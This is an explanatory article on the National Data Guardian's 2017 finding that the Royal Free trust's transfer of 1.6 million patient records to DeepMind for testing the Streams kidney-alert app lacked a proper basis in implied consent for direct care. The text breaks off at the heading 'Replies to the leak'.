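# Fiona Caldicott's 2017 letter on the Royal Free and DeepMind: why testing an app was not "direct care"

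## Streams, the 1.6 million records and the rule on implied consent

On 20 February 2017 Dame Fiona Caldicott, England's National Data Guardian (NDG), wrote to the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust about 1.6 million identifiable patient records. The trust had passed the records to DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence company owned by Google, which was building a phone app for the trust's doctors. Caldicott, whose role was to advise on how the health service uses confidential information, concluded that the trust had transferred the records to test the app and not to care for patients. The trust's justification, "implied consent for direct care", was therefore not an appropriate legal basis. Her conclusion mattered well beyond this app because any hospital that develops software with an outside company has to test it before doctors depend on it. It also contributed to a July 2017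 ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998.

### The app and its data

The app, Streams, dealt with acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function that can end in dialysis, a transplant or death. Doctors detect it by measuring creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. They can learn little from a single reading, because normal levels vary from person to person. A level of 100 micromoles per litre is unremarkable in a muscular young man, but it is a warning sign in a frail woman whose earlier results were near 50, because her level has doubled. In June 2014 NHS England told hospitals to adopt a standard algorithm that compares each new creatinine result with the patient's earlier ones and flags a worrying rise.

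Streams ran that national algorithm and used no machine learning. DeepMind's contribution was to send the alert straight to a clinician's phone, with the patient's history beside it. Before the app, according to the Centre for Public Impact, non-specialists normally went through the results in a batch at the end of the day, sometimes hours after the laboratory had them. Once in use at the Royal Free, Streams analysed 2,211 blood tests on a typical day and picked out 66 changes in kidney function. But the trade news site Digital Health reported in *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017) that the trust deployed the app only in January 2017. For more than a year after DeepMind began receiving the records, Streams was a prototype under test.

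The trust's clinicians first approached DeepMind in July 2015, and an eight-page information sharing agreement followed at the end of September. The ICO dated it to 30 September, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, but *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, by the legal scholar Julia Powles and the journalist Hal Hodson (2017), gives the 29th. Their paper is the fullest account of the deal, and a hostile one. The agreement named the trust as data controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and DeepMind as data processor, which may act only on the controller's instructions. Google UK Limited signed for DeepMind.

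DeepMind began processing the records on 18 November 2015. They included the results of every blood test at the Royal Free over the previous five years, along with demographic details, diagnoses, procedures, and records of inpatient stays, critical care and visits to accident and emergency. Some of this information, such as diabetes, kidney stones or a past transplant, bears directly on the kidneys, but some plainly does not. The transfer would have included someone who had a broken arm set in 2012 and never came back. Neither the trust nor DeepMind had told these patients about the transfer or asked their permission.

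Sources differ on what the figure of 1.6 million refers to. MedCity News (2016) gave it as the number of patients the three hospitals see in a year, while the ICO gave it as the number of partial records, covering people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. The ICO's account is more reliable because it came from an investigation.

The Streams alert system held the records of people who were not in hospital partly because it needed earlier results to compare with a new blood test, and nobody can know in advance which former patients will return. Stephen Powis, the trust's medical director, explained this to Caldicott in a letter of 1 July, the Royal Free Hospital's *Request for information* (2016). The national algorithm requires one year of earlier creatinine results. Powis wrote that clinicians often look further back, for instance to see that a patient has had four kidney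 injuries in three years or once received a transplant. DeepMind acknowledged that the algorithm misses some cases and flags others wrongly, which gives a doctor more reason to want the history.

This is a decent argument for keeping old creatinine results but a weaker one for keeping five years of everything. The algorithm needs only one year of one kind of test, and the case for transferring the rest depends on what a clinician might find useful some day. The trust said AKI affects more than one in six inpatients, from which Powles and Hodson infer that as many as five sixths of patients might never need the app, though they concede the number is very uncertain. They add that the argument for holding these records would also entitle DeepMind to those of every NHS patient in the country, since any of them might one day turn up at a hospital that uses Streams. The privacy campaign group medConfidential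 said the hardest records to justify were those of a patient who visited accident and emergency, had no blood test and will not return, because the app has no baseline to keep for that person.

The agreement does not fit the baseline explanation well. Its stated reason for including five years of history, in the passage that medConfidential reproduces, was "to aid service evaluation and audit of the new product". Powles and Hodson point out that the agreement also went beyond kidneys, allowing for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and that no clause ruled out artificial intelligence. Google insisted that it would not do everything the agreement allowed. Nothing in the public record contradicts that for Streams, but patients had only the company's assurance to rely on.

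### How the arrangement became public

DeepMind announced Streams on 24 February 2016 without mentioning how much data it involved or what kind. On 29 April the magazine *New Scientist* published the agreement, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request, and an article questioning the scope of the transfer. A Google spokesperson told MedCity News that the company had made "all this public" two months earlier. But medConfidential looked for any public mention of historic bulk data at the February launch and found none. By 4 May the story was on the front page of the *Daily Mail*, and the BBC had run a headline describing the records as going to Google "for research".

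The word "research" raised a legal problem because research on identifiable records without patients' consent requires approval through the Health Research Authority, a national body, and neither party had obtained that approval for this transfer. The trust had already told *New Scientist* that it supplied the data "for the purpose of direct clinical care only". Direct care needs no research approval and, usually, no signature from the patient. From then on, the dispute was about whether the transfer counted as direct care.

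### Two bodies of law

The duty of confidentiality is the older of the two bodies of law that governed the transfer. Under this duty, which judges developed case by case, a person who receives information in confidence may not disclose it without a lawful justification. Caldicott's 2013 Information Governance Review, a government-commissioned study of how health and care bodies share information, lists four such justifications: the patient's consent, a statutory power, a court order, and a public interest that outweighs the benefit of keeping medical information confidential.

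The Data Protection Act 1998, by contrast, required every data controller to comply with data protection principles, the first of which was fair and lawful processing. The controller also had to meet a condition from Schedule 2 and, for sensitive data such as health records, another from Schedule 3. According to Powles and Hodson, the relevant Schedule 3 condition was that the processing had to be necessary for "medical purposes" and carried out by a health professional or someone with an equivalent duty of confidentiality. The Act counted research and the management of health services as medical purposes, so a hospital could meet that condition with work unrelated to the treatment of a particular patient.

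A trust could not avoid the duty of confidentiality by relying on the Data Protection Act, because the Act's first principle required processing to be lawful. A trust that disclosed records in breach of confidence therefore breached the Act as well. The ICO's guidance under the later data protection regime also lists breach of a duty of confidence among the things that can make processing unlawful. But complying with the Act does not cure a breach of confidence. The 2013 Review instructed health bodies to treat a disclosure with no basis in confidentiality law as a data breach, even if it met every requirement of the Act. So if implied consent failed and the trust had no other justification, the disclosure breached both the duty of confidentiality and the Act.

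### What implied consent covers

Suppose a woman has blood tests at a hospital clinic and the consultant sends the results to her GP without asking her to sign a form. She expects the GP to receive them and carry on with her treatment. The law treats her conduct as agreement. If she objects, the consultant should explain the risks and then generally respect her objection.

The 2013 Review confined implied consent to direct care. Its glossary, which Caldicott quoted in *Request for information* (2016), defines direct care as clinical, social or public health activity concerned with preventing, investigating and treating illness and "the alleviation of suffering of an identified individual". Research, commissioning and most public health work may benefit patients a great deal, but the Review classed them as indirect care because they serve groups of people rather than an identified individual.

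Caldicott's panel also set three tests, and a disclosure must pass all of them. The person sharing the information must be a registered professional or a member of that professional's direct care team. The activity must be a form of direct care within the scope set by the professional's regulator. The professional must also have a "legitimate relationship" with the patient, which typically means that the patient came to them, accepted a referral to them, or heard about a proposed communication and did not object. Even when a disclosure passes all three tests, the professional should share only relevant information. The panel's general rule was to ask the patient before sharing a whole record.

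The tests rest on an older requirement that consent is valid only if the person knows what they are agreeing to. Caldicott called this "no surprises". Alan Hassey, a GP on her advisory panel, gave an example from his own practice in a December 2016 article, *Reasonable expectations*. Some twenty years earlier, a hospital diabetes specialist had asked him for data on local patients, hoping to spot patterns and improve treatment. Hassey extracted the data and later told one of the patients about the project with some pride. The man was appalled, because he worked at that hospital and had hidden his diabetes from colleagues for fear of harming his prospects. Both doctors were well-meaning clinicians, but the specialist was not treating this man. Hassey retrieved the data and removed the identifying details.

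The Streams transfer looks very different from the consultant's letter to the GP. The recipient was a technology company, and most of the patients had never had a kidney injury. These differences did not necessarily rule out implied consent. Hospitals use outside suppliers to run their record systems without asking patients to consent to each one, and the trust regarded DeepMind as such a supplier, working under its instructions. Powles and Hodson doubt that description because DeepMind seemed to have wide discretion over how it handled the data. They accept that implied consent would cover patients who had the blood test and whom clinicians then monitored for AKI, but object to relying on it for everyone else in the dataset.

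Caldicott's eventual objection went further, because it depended on what the trust was using the records for at the time of the transfer. The app was still a prototype that no doctor could rely on, so it was not being used to treat anyone, including kidney patients. By her reasoning, even a much smaller transfer, limited to people with AKI, would have needed a legal basis other than implied consent if its purpose was to test the app.

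The 2013 definition of direct care includes assuring safe and high-quality care "through local audit". That phrase might have helped the trust, since checking an app for errors loosely counts as assuring safety. But the Review describes audit as the systematic evaluation of care against explicit criteria. Testing whether an unfinished product works is a different exercise, even though the agreement used the word "audit" for it.

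### The other routes

A hospital that cannot rely on implied consent can ask patients for explicit consent. This is clear but slow, and nearly unworkable for 1.6 million people, some of whom had moved away or died. The hospital can instead apply under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which allows the Health Secretary to set aside the duty of confidentiality for defined medical purposes when asking everyone is impractical. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, a committee of the Health Research Authority that is outside the project, examines the application before the hospital shares any data.

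The trust and DeepMind did not apply. Powles and Hodson believe an application could have legitimised many aspects of the project, but they note that storing and formatting a whole trust's records to treat a fraction of its patients later does not naturally fit any of the circumstances described in the section 251 regulations. The committee might therefore have refused. Projects that can use properly anonymised data avoid this difficulty, and DeepMind took that course in its later research deals with other London institutions.

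### An adviser and a regulator

Caldicott, a psychiatrist, led the government's first review of patient confidentiality in 1997, and NHS bodies still call its rules the Caldicott principles. Jeremy Hunt, then Health Secretary, appointed her as the first National Data Guardian in November 2014.

Caldicott's post as National Data Guardian carried prestige but very little power, and it had no statutory basis until 2019. In October 2016 she told the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, that she did not yet have even the formal advice-giving powers that the government intended to create (*The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind*, 2016). She could ask the trust questions, which it answered willingly, and publish her opinion, but she could not fine anyone or order the return of the records. She also could not decide whether the trust had breached its duty of confidentiality,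 because only the courts can rule on the common law, a limit that the National Data Guardian (2018) acknowledged in later correspondence. However, no court had tested the boundaries of implied consent in the NHS, and the trust was relying on a definition from Caldicott's own review, so her reading of it carried about as much authority as an opinion without legal force can.

The ICO could require an organisation to sign an undertaking to change its practices, impose a penalty of up to £500,000 for a serious breach, or prosecute. In 2012 it had fined Brighton and Sussex University Hospitals NHS Trust £325,000 for failing to wipe patient records from old hard drives. But its remit was the Data Protection Act, and the lawfulness of the processing in this case depended partly on a question of medical confidentiality, which Caldicott and her panel understood better. The two offices divided the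 work at Denham's request. *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), Caldicott's letter of 16 December to the trust, describes the arrangement, in which the ICO would lead on the case and she would advise it on implied consent.

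## How Caldicott reached her view, May to December 2016

Caldicott reached her conclusion over seven months of letters and panel meetings. In June 2016 she still believed that some of the trust's doctors were using Streams on a trial basis. The trust told her in July that they were not, and by October she was relying on that answer to reject the trust's legal basis. Very little of this was public at the time. According to the National Data Guardian's *Request for information about Royal Free's work with DeepMind* (2017), her office refused a request for the correspondence in January 2017 because the ICO was still investigating. It released the letters only after the investigation ended.

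### The invitation and the panel meeting

Caldicott first wrote to David Sloman, the trust's chief executive, on 12 May 2016, about two weeks after *New Scientist* published the agreement. In *Google DeepMind* (2016), she told him that she did not want to interfere with the ICO, which had already contacted the trust. She was interested in how hospitals were using patient data with new technology, and whether this raised broader questions about confidentiality. She invited the trust to her advisory panel's next meeting and said DeepMind was welcome too. The National Data Guardian's *Freedom of Information Request* (2017) explains that Sloman and Caldicott spoke by telephone on 17 May, in place of a written reply, and agreed that the trust and DeepMind would both attend.

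The seven visitors at the meeting on 26 May included Stephen Powis, the trust's medical director, and Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had signed the 2015 agreement. According to the minutes published by the National Data Guardian (2016), they discussed the project's clinical aims, data sharing and security, what the public had been able to find out, and plans for the app and its algorithm.

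Caldicott found the discussion useful but short. On 13 June she wrote to Powis, setting out her understanding in eleven points in *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel* (2016) and asking him to correct any mistakes. She understood that the trust regarded the whole project as direct care and therefore relied on patients' implied consent. She noted that the trust's website told patients it shared information with other organisations, including some outside the NHS, but did not mention DeepMind. She also wrote that the trust had given the app to a limited number of clinicians "as a pilot exercise" and was waiting for their feedback before a wider rollout.

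She also asked why the contract she had seen in the media looked like one between two data controllers, when the trust called DeepMind a data processor. She asked whether the trust thought it had shared a proportionate amount of confidential data, and whether the developers were keeping hazard logs, the records of possible dangers to patients that a clinical safety process requires.

### The trust's defence

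Powis replied for the Royal Free Hospital on 1 July, with answers the trust had prepared with DeepMind. His main argument was that "the use of Streams by clinicians in the fulfilment of their duties" is direct care. A doctor would use the information in the app to help decide how to treat a particular patient, and this purpose would stay the same even as the group of patients changed from day to day. Powis contrasted this with systems that search many people's records for research or to find trends across a population, and that clinicians do not use at the bedside.

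He also maintained that DeepMind was only a data processor and used the data solely to provide the service. The trust had made a similar argument publicly in May, when it said that IT companies throughout the NHS routinely process patient data for direct care under implied consent. Digital Health's *Google DeepMind and Royal Free in five-year deal* (2016) quotes this statement.

Powis argued that the transfer was proportionate because a former patient might return and come to avoidable harm if the app could not show a doctor relevant history. He added that the trust could not have built Streams on top of its existing systems and needed a separate store of data for it. Most of that data would be unused at any given moment, and a doctor would see only the records of the patient in question. Powles and Hodson propose instead fetching a patient's history only after the patient has had the blood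 test that can trigger an alert. If the trust's systems could not handle such requests in real time, they write, "they ought to". Building that capability would take work, but the alternative shows that the transfer of everyone's records followed from an engineering choice as well as from clinical need.

Powis's last argument concerned testing. The trust had tested a prototype on 14–16 December 2015, 6–12 February 2016 and 9–11 May 2016, with technical support from DeepMind. Staff checked basic functions such as the wireless connection, and whether the app was practical to use in a hospital. They also checked whether the patient, location, consultant and clinical history it displayed matched the hospital's existing systems. Powis wrote that testing on live data was normal practice and a safety requirement before a hospital could authorise any new IT system, citing an NHS standard, ISB0160.

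This is the strongest part of the reply. An app that attaches one patient's creatinine results to another patient's name could lead a doctor to treat the wrong person, and a hospital should find such a fault before anyone depends on the software. But a safety standard that requires a test does not by itself give the hospital a legal basis for disclosing confidential records to run it. The three tests also took only thirteen days in total, while DeepMind had been processing the records for more than seven months when Powis wrote.

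### The correction

Powis agreed with Caldicott's summary of the state of the app, but then wrote that Streams was "not currently in use" at the hospital and that only small-scale testing of a pre-production prototype had taken place. Caldicott had described a pilot, in which a few doctors use a new tool while treating their patients and an alert might change that treatment. In the tests Powis described, staff compared the app with the hospital's existing systems, and the patients' treatment continued to depend on those systems.

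Powis wrote that Streams "was not, and will not be relied on for patient care" until the safety checks were complete. In the same letter, he told Caldicott that DeepMind had used the data only for the direct care of patients. Both statements can be true only if preparing a tool for use in care is itself care. The trust needed to defend that claim, but Powis did not argue for it. He based his case for direct care on what doctors would do with the finished app, and his case for the five-year history on the harm that might follow "once Streams is fully deployed".

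Caldicott had also understood that the trust was sharing inpatient data and might add outpatient and GP data in future. Powis told her that the data already included outpatient and GP blood test results, which the algorithm needed to work out a patient's baseline. This would also cause the trust difficulty in October.

### Huppert's third category

Caldicott's panel first considered the reply on 6 July and put off a fuller review until its next meeting, according to the National Data Guardian (2016). The same day, Caldicott received an email from Julian Huppert, a former MP who chaired a panel of nine unpaid reviewers appointed by DeepMind to scrutinise its health work. Huppert did not simply endorse the trust's position on this question, although Powles and Hodson doubted that reviewers hand-picked by DeepMind would seriously challenge the company.

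The campaign group medConfidential had asked the reviewers whether Streams counted as direct care. Huppert wrote that they had tried to decide and could not, because the definition left "an unhelpful grey area". He was thinking of the many patients whose records DeepMind held to have a baseline in case they came back. He asked Caldicott to say where direct care ended, and suggested she consider whether there was a third category, between direct and indirect care, for such cases. He thought it should carry "significantly stronger requirements", such as a log of every access to the data and a duty to notify patients.

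The proposal had some merit. Patients would have learned of the transfer, which they did not under the trust's reading of direct care, and hospitals would not have had to fit an unfamiliar project into one of two old categories. But Huppert did not say what would make the disclosure lawful. Even with safeguards such as logs and notices, a hospital still needs consent or some other justification under the duty of confidentiality. Huppert's grey area also concerned patients who might never need the app, whereas Caldicott eventually decided the matter on the ground that the trust was not yet using it to treat anyone.

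Caldicott replied on 29 July that the teams behind her 1997 and 2013 reviews had thought hard about the definition, and that her latest review, published on the day of Huppert's email, had received no evidence that she needed to revisit or clarify it. She quoted the 2013 wording and offered to talk once her panel had finished with the trust's information. On 26 August she forwarded the exchange to the Royal Free Hospital.

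Less than two months after that answer, her panel discussed the subject anyway. According to the minutes (National Data Guardian, 2016), the agenda for 19 September included an item called "Re-visiting 'direct care' and 'implied consent'", for which Alan Hassey, the GP on the panel, had drafted a paper. Caldicott never changed the definition in her correspondence with the trust, but the panel evidently thought the existing wording needed some explanation, which was much of what Huppert had asked for.

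### The October letters

At the same meeting the panel agreed that Caldicott should write to two regulators before she approached the trust again. She wanted to be sure that doing so would not interfere with the regulators' work. On 12 October she sent her concerns to Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner. She also sent a nearly identical letter to Ian Hudson, chief executive of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices.

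Her main concern was the legal basis for sharing the data. The trust had relied on implied consent because it intended clinicians to use Streams for direct care. But the trust had also told her that the app was not in use and that it had only tested a prototype. It therefore seemed clear to her that clinicians had not yet used the app for direct care, and she concluded that implied consent was not an appropriate basis. Both premises came from Powis's letter, so she did not need to dispute any of the trust's facts. She also did not need to decide how many of the 1.6 million people might one day benefit.

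Caldicott also thought that the trust had not made enough effort to inform patients about the sharing or to let them object. The trust called its contract with DeepMind an agreement between a controller and a processor, but she found elements of an agreement between two controllers and believed it lacked some of the controls that the data needed. Powles and Hodson go further and call DeepMind arguably a joint controller. Lawyers commissioned by Huppert's panel found instead that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, which made the trust responsible for any failings over the testing (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Caldicott's criticism of the contract holds either way, because a company can act as a processor even when its contract is badly drafted.

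The published agreement did not cover the GP blood tests, and each GP practice was the data controller for its own patients' results. Caldicott therefore intended to ask whether the trust had made the appropriate agreements with those practices. She also thought the trust should have started the project with a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of the risks to the people whose data a project uses. Powles and Hodson report that an assessment began on 8 October 2015, after the agreement had been signed, and that it covered neither the historical records nor the patients who would never have the relevant blood test.

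Finally, Caldicott believed that Streams was a medical device and that the trust should not deploy it until DeepMind had met the MHRA's requirements. DeepMind was by then seeking to comply. Suleyman later defended the company's earlier failure to register by telling *Wired* that it had been "really only in testing and development" (quoted in medConfidential's *Deepmind try again*, 2016). Device regulation and confidentiality law set different tests, so the company could in principle be right about registration while the trust was right about direct care, but Suleyman's description of the work was much closer to Caldicott's than to the trust's.

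Caldicott planned to recommend that the trust resolve all these issues before continuing the project. She told the regulators she would also like to suggest that the trust suspend any monthly updates and consider retrieving the data from DeepMind, since the trust was not using the app.

### The replacement agreement

Meanwhile, the trust and DeepMind were replacing the contract she had criticised. On 10 November they signed a services agreement and an information processing agreement, and the trust ended its arrangement with Google UK Limited. They announced the new five-year partnership on 22 November.

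The contract was now with DeepMind itself, and the two organisations published the agreements with some redactions. The terms set out in more detail what DeepMind would do and how it would protect the data. In *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology* (2016), Suleyman promised that the company would log all access to the data, and said it was building a system that would let the trust check who had looked at a record and why. Huppert's panel later judged the new contract "much improved" and more typical of the NHS's dealings with IT suppliers. The trust also prepared leaflets, posters and banners to tell patients how it used their information.

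In *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership* (2016), Royal Free said that DeepMind would process similar types of data as before, including identifiable historical records, for the same number of patients. The planned uses, however, grew to include sepsis, organ failure and a tool for managing clinical tasks. DeepMind had registered the app with the MHRA, and the trust expected to give it to clinicians early in 2017. Phil Booth of medConfidential repeated the group's objection about patients who might never return.

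The new contract addressed several of Caldicott's concerns about the future, but it could not provide a legal basis for what the trust had done in November 2015. The ICO told The Register that it was still investigating and was working with the National Data Guardian (*Google DeepMind inks 5-year agreement with NHS for 'Streams' app*, 2016).

Powis sent the new documents to Caldicott on 25 November. They included a new privacy impact assessment dated 17 November, which the trust had once again completed after signing. He wrote that the Royal Free Hospital hoped these efforts put the work "on a robust footing for the future", and asked when she expected to finish and when she might discuss her views with the trust. Six weeks earlier she had told two regulators that the legal basis for the work was inappropriate, but nothing in the published letters suggests that Powis knew.

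### The December letter

The panel discussed the documents on 29 November and agreed that Caldicott should reply. It also asked one of its members, Martin Severs, to report on the use of health data in deploying new systems (National Data Guardian, 2016), so it had begun to see the question as wider than the Royal Free.

Caldicott wrote to Powis on 16 December, apologising for the delay. Her letter omitted most of what she had told the regulators in October. She did not mention the GP blood tests, the privacy assessment or the retrieval of the data, and she no longer criticised the contract. She was now leaving the lead to the ICO, and the new agreement and the MHRA registration had dealt with some of her points. These changes probably explain much of what she left out.

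On the remaining question, however, her position had become broader. In October she had based her argument on the fact that no clinician had yet used Streams to provide care. A hospital might have concluded that it could solve the problem by giving an unfinished app to a few doctors. In December she stated a general rule that work to develop new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if its developers intend it for direct care in the end.

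She added a second ground, which she had not used in October. Implied consent is appropriate only if the disclosure fits what people would reasonably expect, within a legitimate relationship between patient and professional. Caldicott and her panel did not believe that the trust's sharing of data with DeepMind met this condition. This ground depends on what patients who went to the Royal Free for treatment would have expected the hospital to do with their records, and not only on whether the use was labelled "direct care". Very few could have expected the hospital to send their records to a technology company to help build an app.

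Caldicott did not respond to Powis's point that safety rules required the trust to test on live data. She also did not say what other legal basis a hospital should use for such tests, or when a new system stops being under development and becomes part of care. A system is arguably both when a doctor acts on its alert while engineers are still changing the software.

She told Powis she would publish a short statement of her views on her website and asked him to respond by 11 January. The trust replied on 22 December.

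## The letter of 20 February 2017 and its leak

In his reply of 22 December, Powis (2016) objected mainly to one implication of Caldicott's letter. She had written about work to "develop" new technology, and he took this to mean that DeepMind had built Streams with identifiable patient data. He denied it. The trust had only ever used patient information to test the app "in a live environment prior to full deployment", he wrote, in line with clinical safety requirements, and he apologised if earlier letters had left this unclear. (The file name of the released copy gives the year as 2017, but the letter bears the date 22 December 2016, and the National Data Guardian's list of the correspondence agrees.)

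The trust had good reason to care about the difference. Engineers who write software using real records can adjust the product to fit them, which benefits the company that owns it. Staff who check that a nearly finished app shows the right result under the right name are doing what a hospital does before it switches on any new system. But Powis did not argue that such checks are "direct care", and neither that term nor "implied consent" appears in his letter.

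He also asked to meet Caldicott or members of her panel before she made any public statement, and apologised that this might take the trust past her deadline of 11 January.

### Back before the panel

The meeting took place on 24 January. Powis brought a colleague, Tosh Mondal, and DeepMind sent Will Cavendish and Andrew Eland. They described how they had designed, developed, tested and deployed the app, and what type of data they had used at each stage, according to the minutes published by the National Data Guardian. Caldicott needed this breakdown to judge Powis's distinction. The panel asked for more detail on the scope of the data and on dealings with the medical devices regulator, and Caldicott promised to write to Powis with its conclusions.

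Two other contacts are known only through medConfidential, which had complained to regulators about the transfer in June 2016. According to the timeline in its *Google DeepMind and the Royal Free* (2017), drawn from dates in the February letter, DeepMind wrote to the panel on 20 January and reconfirmed on 15 February that direct care was the sole legal basis. The group may have named the wrong organisation for the second contact. In the passage quoted in its *Google DeepMind unlawfully copied the medical records of 1.6 million NHS patients*, the Royal Free confirmed both the transfer of 1.6 million identifiable records and the reliance on implied consent. The Royal Free is also more likely to have made the second contact because, as the data controller, it had to supply the legal basis.

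By mid-February, the trust had told Caldicott that it had used the records only for testing and that it had shared them on the basis of implied consent for direct care. She wrote to Powis on 20 February that these two statements were inconsistent.

### Old and new wording

Caldicott's office never included the February letter in its releases. The correspondence it published in August 2017 stops at December 2016, and the National Data Guardian's (2019) list of exchanges with the ICO starts in October 2017. The text became public only because Sky News obtained a copy. Several outlets quoted long passages from it, and their quotations agree. Caldicott also repeated a central sentence in a later letter to the ICO (National Data Guardian, 2018). The main steps of her argument are therefore well attested.

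Much of what the press quoted from the February letter had already appeared, almost word for word, in the December letter. This included the rule that developing technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", the condition that sharing must match people's reasonable expectations, and the closing warning that harm may follow if organisations do not handle data openly and securely. Digital Health and DOTmed, a medical trade site, both quoted the sentence about development. The reasoning Caldicott added in February concerned testing. Powis had just told her that the data played no part in development, so anyone who read only the quoted sentence would think she had ignored him.

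### The argument

Caldicott began by writing that, "taking into account what you have now clarified", she and her panel believed the 1.6 million records had gone to DeepMind "for the testing of the Streams application" and not to provide direct care (quoted in IT Pro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*). Powis had told her in December that the records were used for testing, while trying to show that they were not used for development.

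She then reasoned that clinicians could not rely on Streams to treat patients while it was still being tested. The trust had said this too, and according to DOTmed her letter quoted Powis's statements from July saying so.

Caldicott also allowed that the tests might have helped someone. Any part the app might have played in direct care, she wrote, "would have been limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer". This was more careful than her position in October, which had depended on the fact that no clinician had used Streams for care. If a doctor comparing the app with the hospital's own system during a test had noticed a rise in creatinine that the ward had missed, and had treated the patient, that patient would have received care. But the trust had not sent DeepMind 1.6 million records to catch such cases, so even several such patients would not change her conclusion.

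Caldicott therefore considered that sharing the records for this purpose "would not have been within the reasonable expectation of patients". If patients could not have expected their hospital to send their records to a company to test an app, turning up for treatment did not amount to agreement, and the trust's legal basis failed.

Caldicott's reasoning holds even if Powis was right to distinguish development from testing, because both take place before anyone can rely on the app to treat a patient. She had probably never meant "develop" as narrowly as he read it, since the National Data Guardian's December letter had described the question as one about the development of technology "prior to deployment". After February his reading no longer mattered, because the trust would have needed a different legal basis even if DeepMind's engineers had never looked at a real record while writing the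 software.

Caldicott judged the transfer by what the trust was using the records for at the time, which was testing. The trust's best answer would have been that the transfer had two purposes, testing first and care afterwards. Streams did go on using identifiable historical records after it went live in January 2017. On this view, the testing was a stage in setting up a clinical service, like calibrating a new scanner before using it on patients. Caldicott's approach suits this case better, because more than a year passed between the first processing and the launch, and nobody could be sure that the app would pass its tests. If it had failed, DeepMind would have held the records of 1.6 million people, and no doctor would have used the app to treat any of them.

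Her reasoning is harder to apply to short tests. Taken strictly, it covers a hospital that loads real records into a new system the night before launch as well as one that does so fourteen months earlier. Most patients would probably not mind the overnight test, and might be alarmed to learn that the hospital had skipped it.

The trust used this point in May, when it published a comment from David Myers, one of its patient governors and a kidney patient for 25 years: "I would expect that any new services had been thoroughly tested before use". Most patients would no doubt agree, but they might not expect a hospital to send a Google subsidiary an identifiable record of an old broken arm to test its software. Caldicott does not seem to have cited any survey of the Royal Free's patients. She and her panel were judging what a reasonable patient would think, as the courts do in confidentiality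 cases.

### The limits of her opinion

Caldicott told the trust that its chosen legal basis for the transfer was inappropriate, but she did not declare the transfer unlawful. She passed her view to the ICO, which ruled more than four months later.

Caldicott wrote that she and her panel "entirely accept the importance of careful clinical safety testing", in a passage quoted in National Health Executive's *Patient data shared with Google on ‘inappropriate legal basis’, says NDG* (2017). She did not dispute that Streams was useful, and wrote that she and the panel "keenly appreciate" what such technologies can do for patients.

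She also acknowledged a gap in the rules, writing that further guidance would help organisations that develop and test new technology where the work "might require the use of identifiable patient data at some stages". So she accepted that synthetic or anonymised records would not always be enough. She told the trust that the Department of Health was looking at the existing guidance. At the January meeting, her panel had discussed a draft by Martin Severs on how the health service should govern software that supports or makes clinical decisions. It had decided to wait for a Royal Society report on machine learning. In the meantime, a hospital with an app to test knew that it could not rely on implied consent, but had no clear instruction about what to use instead.

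In its public statement, the trust said that Caldicott had "not raised any issues" with the way Streams now operated, which was accurate. Its head of external affairs, Ian Lloyd (2017), went further in *Royal Free London/DeepMind media coverage 16th May 2017*, telling local organisations that she "did not find any issues" with the live app or with the agreements of November 2016. That sounds as if she had examined the live service and cleared it, but her letter concerned the original transfer. In October 2017 her office and the ICO were still exchanging emails about the legal basis for live use.

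### Three months out of public view

By 20 March Caldicott's office had a new plan for making her views public. According to the National Data Guardian's minutes for that day, it intended to make an announcement at the same time as the ICO, once the ICO's investigation was over. When Powles and Hodson published their paper that month, her office said she had "provided a view on this matter" to assist the ICO, but did not say what the view was. In late February, within about a week of receiving her letter, the trust had issued a press release about how Streams was helping patients. medConfidential later complained that the release did not mention her finding.

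Someone had already tried to obtain the earlier correspondence on 19 December 2016, three days after Caldicott's December letter. The request covered everything her office had exchanged that year with DeepMind, and with the Royal Free about DeepMind. It also covered the October letters to the two regulators, which the requester had learned of from the panel's published minutes. The National Data Guardian's *Freedom of Information Requests* (2017) shows that the office refused on 11 January under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which protects information whose release would be likely to prejudice a public authority's inquiry into whether regulatory action is justified. The exemption is not absolute, so the office had to weigh the public interest on each side, and it decided that the public would gain more from an undisturbed ICO investigation than from disclosure.

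That decision was defensible, but while the correspondence remained closed, the public knew of the trust's claim that it had shared the data only for direct care and did not know that Powis had admitted in July 2016 that no clinician was using the app.

Sky News published the February letter on the evening of Monday 15 May 2017, three days after a ransomware attack disrupted hospitals across the NHS. The trust knew the story was coming. Lloyd explained that the trust had invited Sky's cameras in because it feared an article that was "solely negative without our voice". Caldicott's office confirmed to reporters that the letter was genuine, and told Digital Health it would not comment further while the ICO was investigating. The ICO said its investigation was "close to conclusion".

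### Was it an AI project?

Some of the coverage misdescribed what DeepMind had done with the records. 9to5Google reported that the data was for one of several projects "designed to use machine learning" in diagnosis and treatment. HuffPost UK's *NHS Patient Files Row Over Google's DeepMind Initiative* opened by saying that an "artificial intelligence programme" might have received the files, and DOTmed called Streams an "AI app". Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Access to U.K. Health Data Deemed `Inappropriate'* (2017) correctly reported that the app did not use AI. The trust said that nobody had carried out AI research on the data.

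The mistake was easy to make because DeepMind was famous for AI and the trust had plans to use it. Minutes of an April 2016 board meeting, which medConfidential (2018) quoted from *New Scientist*, describe a partnership with DeepMind to develop "artificial intelligence healthcare products" that would build on the kidney app. In its June 2017 letter, medConfidential also pointed to an ethics approval for research on predicting kidney injury with machine learning, which it thought was hard to reconcile with DeepMind's public statements. But these do not show that DeepMind trained a model on the 1.6 million records, and no evidence has emerged that it did. Caldicott's objection did not depend on AI and would apply equally to an app that only displayed blood results.

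### Replies to the leak

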